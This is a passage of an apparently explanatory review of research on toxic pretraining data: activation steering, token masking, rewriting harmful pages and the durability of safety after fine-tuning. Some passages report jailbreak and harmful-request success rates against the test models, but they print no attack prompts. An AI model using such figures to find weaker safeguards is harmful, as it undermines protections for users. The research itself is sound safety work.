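Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the product is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions on the same line. Suppose the directions for toxicity and religion overlap by 0.8. Moving the activity 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the direction for religion, and the model may start to make mistakes about churches. With an overlap of 0.2, the activity moves only 2 units along the direction for religion.

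If a model has *N* concepts and only *M* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

or more. Li and colleagues built a toy model with 12 patterns to learn and 4 dimensions, for which the minimum is 0.43. They then made some of the patterns rare in its training data. The rare patterns were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them. They repeated this with ten random seeds for each dataset.

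Toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, so by analogy its direction should overlap heavily with others. The researchers didn't measure this overlap in Olmo-1B itself. They trained probes, simple classifiers that each use the activity of one small part of the model to distinguish toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, and more of the probes reached high accuracy. This supports the idea that training on 4chan text makes the model represent toxicity more clearly, but it's weaker evidence about overlap with other concepts.

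### Correcting the model as it writes

To test whether these models were easier to correct, Li and colleagues used activation steering. The software finds the 30 parts of the model whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text. As the model writes each word, it shifts their activity away from toxicity:

new activity = old activity − strength × toxicity direction

The intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged. It was applied at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, labelled weak, medium and strong below. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, using prompts from two standard collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. "Loss" measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher number means more damage.

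| Correction | Clean text only: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | With 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Even a weak correction made it less toxic than the clean model and only slightly worsened its predictions. Toxicity after correction was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Above that share, the corrected models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the corrected clean model.

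The strong correction is less attractive when loss is considered along with toxicity. It raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 46% less probability than before. For the clean model, the reduction was only about 24%. It is therefore fairer to compare the two models at similar loss than at the same correction strength. The clean model with the strong correction has a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model with the medium correction has a loss of 2.85. In this comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The benefit of training on 4chan data seems real, but at the higher correction strengths it depends heavily on the test.

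One reason may be that Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen. If the corrections used those same probes, they would work best on that dataset.

Other corrections besides steering also worked better on the 4chan model. An instruction to be respectful and avoid stereotypes lowered its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8, while the clean model's stayed at about 31. After preference training (direct preference optimization), the 4chan model scored 13.0 and the clean model 29.7. These two results are more useful to companies than the steering result, because anyone can write an instruction and developers already use preference training. After ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers, the gap between the models was much smaller, with the 4chan model scoring 25.8 and the clean model 28.0.

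The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to bypass safety measures. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

### Where the two studies conflict

Training on less toxic text produced a less biased base model in the BabyLM study and a less toxic one in the 4chan study. The studies support opposite advice about removing toxic text, but Li and colleagues based their argument for keeping it on models after correction, and the BabyLM researchers didn't correct the models in their toxicity experiment. Deleting toxic text may make the base model fairer, while keeping some may make the model easier to correct.

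The experiments also measure different things. ToxiGen comes closer to measuring social bias than most toxicity tests do, because its hostile prompts target 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. But Li and colleagues report only one average across all 13, so a correction that halved abuse of most groups but left abuse of one unchanged could produce a good average. A low toxicity score also does not show that the model has lost its stereotypes.

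Steering might itself add bias. The researchers listed the 50 words and word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction. The clean model's list includes "Gay", and the list for the model trained with 4chan text includes "Jew" and "Jews". Steering a model away from that direction may also make it less likely to mention those groups at all. Nobody has tested this, but the harm would resemble that of a blocklist that deletes harmless pages about gay people.

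Mendu and colleagues estimate that toxic pages are rare even in unfiltered Common Crawl, so a corpus with 10% 4chan posts contains far more abuse than a developer would get by turning off a filter. The 4chan experiment is therefore better evidence for adding a selected amount of hostile text than for leaving web pages unfiltered.

A direct comparison would require training two models, one with toxic text and one without, correcting both until their losses matched, and testing both for stereotypes about each group. This is feasible at the scale of Olmo-1B, since Li and colleagues trained each model in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

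### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

The argument for keeping toxic text in training data is mostly that models need to recognize it. A support chatbot has to understand an abusive message to respond sensibly, whether the customer is insulting staff or quoting an insult in a complaint, but it doesn't need to be able to write one. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two abilities in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*.

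In ordinary training, the penalty for each token is −ln(p), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to that token. The researchers used a different penalty for tokens in toxic sentences:

- The masked version sets the penalty to zero, so the model gets no reward for predicting the toxic sentence.
- The "unlikelihood" version uses −ln(1 − p), which makes the toxic words less probable.

Both versions keep the toxic sentence in the input. If the next sentence in a thread is "Please don't talk about my sister like that", the model can predict it better by understanding the insult before it.

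Wang and colleagues tested this on an almost finished version of OLMo 1B. They replaced about 5% of its last four billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter, and ran each method three times. Both versions recognised toxic text better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and wrote much less of it. Training only on the harmless sentences from those documents didn't improve recognition. The advantages remained after the researchers taught the models to follow instructions.

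A filter that deletes whole documents also removes harmless text. In the documents the classifier scored, 46% of the tokens were in sentences it rated as almost certainly harmless, and only 16% were in sentences it rated as definitely toxic.

The unlikelihood version made the model worse than normal training did at predicting harmless Reddit posts, which suggests that the penalty spread from toxic sentences to the forum's ordinary style. The model could also get worse at predicting a group's everyday language if that language resembles what the classifier flags. Wang and colleagues measured toxicity but not social bias, so they can't say whether this happened.

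*IF-GUIDE* (2025) also describes suppressing individual tokens, but chooses them by estimating how much each contributed to a model's toxic output. This could catch text that looks harmless to a toxicity classifier. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with a model trained without it, and it too worked in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The results cover explicit and implicit toxicity. Implicit toxicity is closer to social bias than swearing is, but measuring it doesn't compare how a model treats different groups.

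The largest gains from token-level filtering come from a study of medical rather than toxic text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program either left them out of the loss or replaced them with a placeholder token.

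Filtering tokens removed more medical knowledge than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of biology knowledge. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30.

The filtered model also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, which seems to contradict the idea that a model must be trained on bad text to reject it. Rathi and Radford explain that the model only has to detect that medical words are unfamiliar. The study didn't test toxicity or social bias, but detecting unfamiliar words wouldn't work for toxicity, because hostile sentences mostly use words that also occur in harmless ones. It would probably work even less well for stereotypes, because no filter can blank out "women" and "nurse"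 without destroying much of what the model should know about both.

### Rewriting harmful pages and explaining them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text they had rated for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They had a language model rewrite many of the riskier pages with an explanation, rather than only deleting them. One page offered a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history and that racism was behind it.

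For the worst pages, the researchers generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned those conversations into articles about ethics. After pretraining, all the models had the same instruction and safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school maths problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
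|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten riskier pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Deleting every page with any risk made the model slightly easier to misuse than leaving the corpus intact. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. That fits the 2023 and 4chan results. But the comparison has no control with the same number of pages removed at random, like the one in the BabyLM study, so losing that much text, harmful or not, could also have contributed.

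Rewriting seems to have helped more here than in the BabyLM study, though the two studies measured different outcomes. The BabyLM researchers asked for rewrites that kept the same meaning in politer words, while Maini and colleagues asked for rewrites that added the context the original lacked. A page that explains why a stereotype is false might well weaken it, but their tests covered harmful requests and unnecessary refusals, not stereotypes.

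In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a rewriting method that preserves meaning. It compares the rewriting model's predictions with those of a small model trained on hate speech, and suppresses the words that the small model favours most. It then produces several versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text and used it to generate 25 continuations of each ToxiGen prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. They found similar improvements in three models with about 7 billion parameters.

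This doesn't contradict the weak BabyLM result. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the new text after the models had been pretrained on the original web text. They also used the same classifier to choose the rewritten sentences and to score the models. A politely worded stereotype would count as a success in their test but would still raise a CrowS-Pairs score.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that most leading methods for removing bias from data have been validated by fine-tuning existing models, not by training new ones. It also cites a finding that swapping the groups mentioned in the data often hides a model's bias instead of removing it, and has little effect on bias after the model is fine-tuned for a task.

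### Would larger models behave the same way?

The BabyLM researchers argue that their small model is a good stand-in for BERT. They applied eight bias-reduction methods to both models after pretraining, and the resulting changes in bias and language ability had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. That correlation is calculated for whichever combination of the two scores matches best, and a high value is easy to get with only eight methods. None of the methods involved deleting toxic text, and BERT is tiny by current standards. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, which they say must still be confirmed on larger ones.

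Model size may affect how well filtering works, but the evidence points in different directions. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough benefit from low-quality text, so the best filter may be none. That conclusion is about low-quality text and general performance, and a model can become more capable by training on unfiltered text while still learning the stereotypes in it.

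The 4chan result could be weaker in larger models. The proposed mechanism depends on concepts being crowded into a limited number of dimensions, and larger models have more dimensions. In the toy model's formula, increasing the dimensions from 4 to 8 for 12 concepts halves the minimum overlap, from 0.43 to 0.21. If toxicity already had a clear direction of its own, extra hostile text would add little. But larger models also learn more concepts, so they may be just as crowded. Li and colleagues present 10% 4chan data as the best share for their small models and advise developers to find their own share by experiment.

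None of these experiments retrained a model of the size that now runs commercial chatbots.

### After a company fine-tunes the model

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support conversations could weaken some of these corrections, just as fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Activation steering is applied while the model runs, so fine-tuning can't erase it. However, fine-tuning changes the activations that steering adjusts, and the old toxicity direction may no longer fit. Whoever hosts the model would have to find the direction again and check the result.

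Preference training is more vulnerable to later fine-tuning, because its effects are in the weights. If fine-tuning undid it, the company would be left with something closer to the base model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the base model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on ToxiGen. They didn't fine-tune their corrected models further, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would survive. This is a good reason for a company to prefer a model trained on toxic text in masked or rewritten form, since less toxicity could resurface.

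Changes made in pretraining do seem to last better. Maini and colleagues also tested inserting a warning marker throughout harmful passages so that the model could learn to avoid similar text. After the maths fine-tuning, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when they had used the marker in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they had introduced it only in instruction training.

Timing within pretraining may matter too. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or text about safety. After the same later training, the models that finished on safety text lost less of their safety on all three tests. On the test with the largest difference, the drop was 35.7 instead of 51.2, averaged over three random seeds. A single pass through the safety text (219 million tokens) worked about as well on that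 test. If this holds for larger models, developers could add safety text at the end of pretraining without retraining from the beginning.

Those two studies measured responses to harmful requests. The evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging for social bias, since Steed and colleagues found that a model can relearn its biases from the fine-tuning data.
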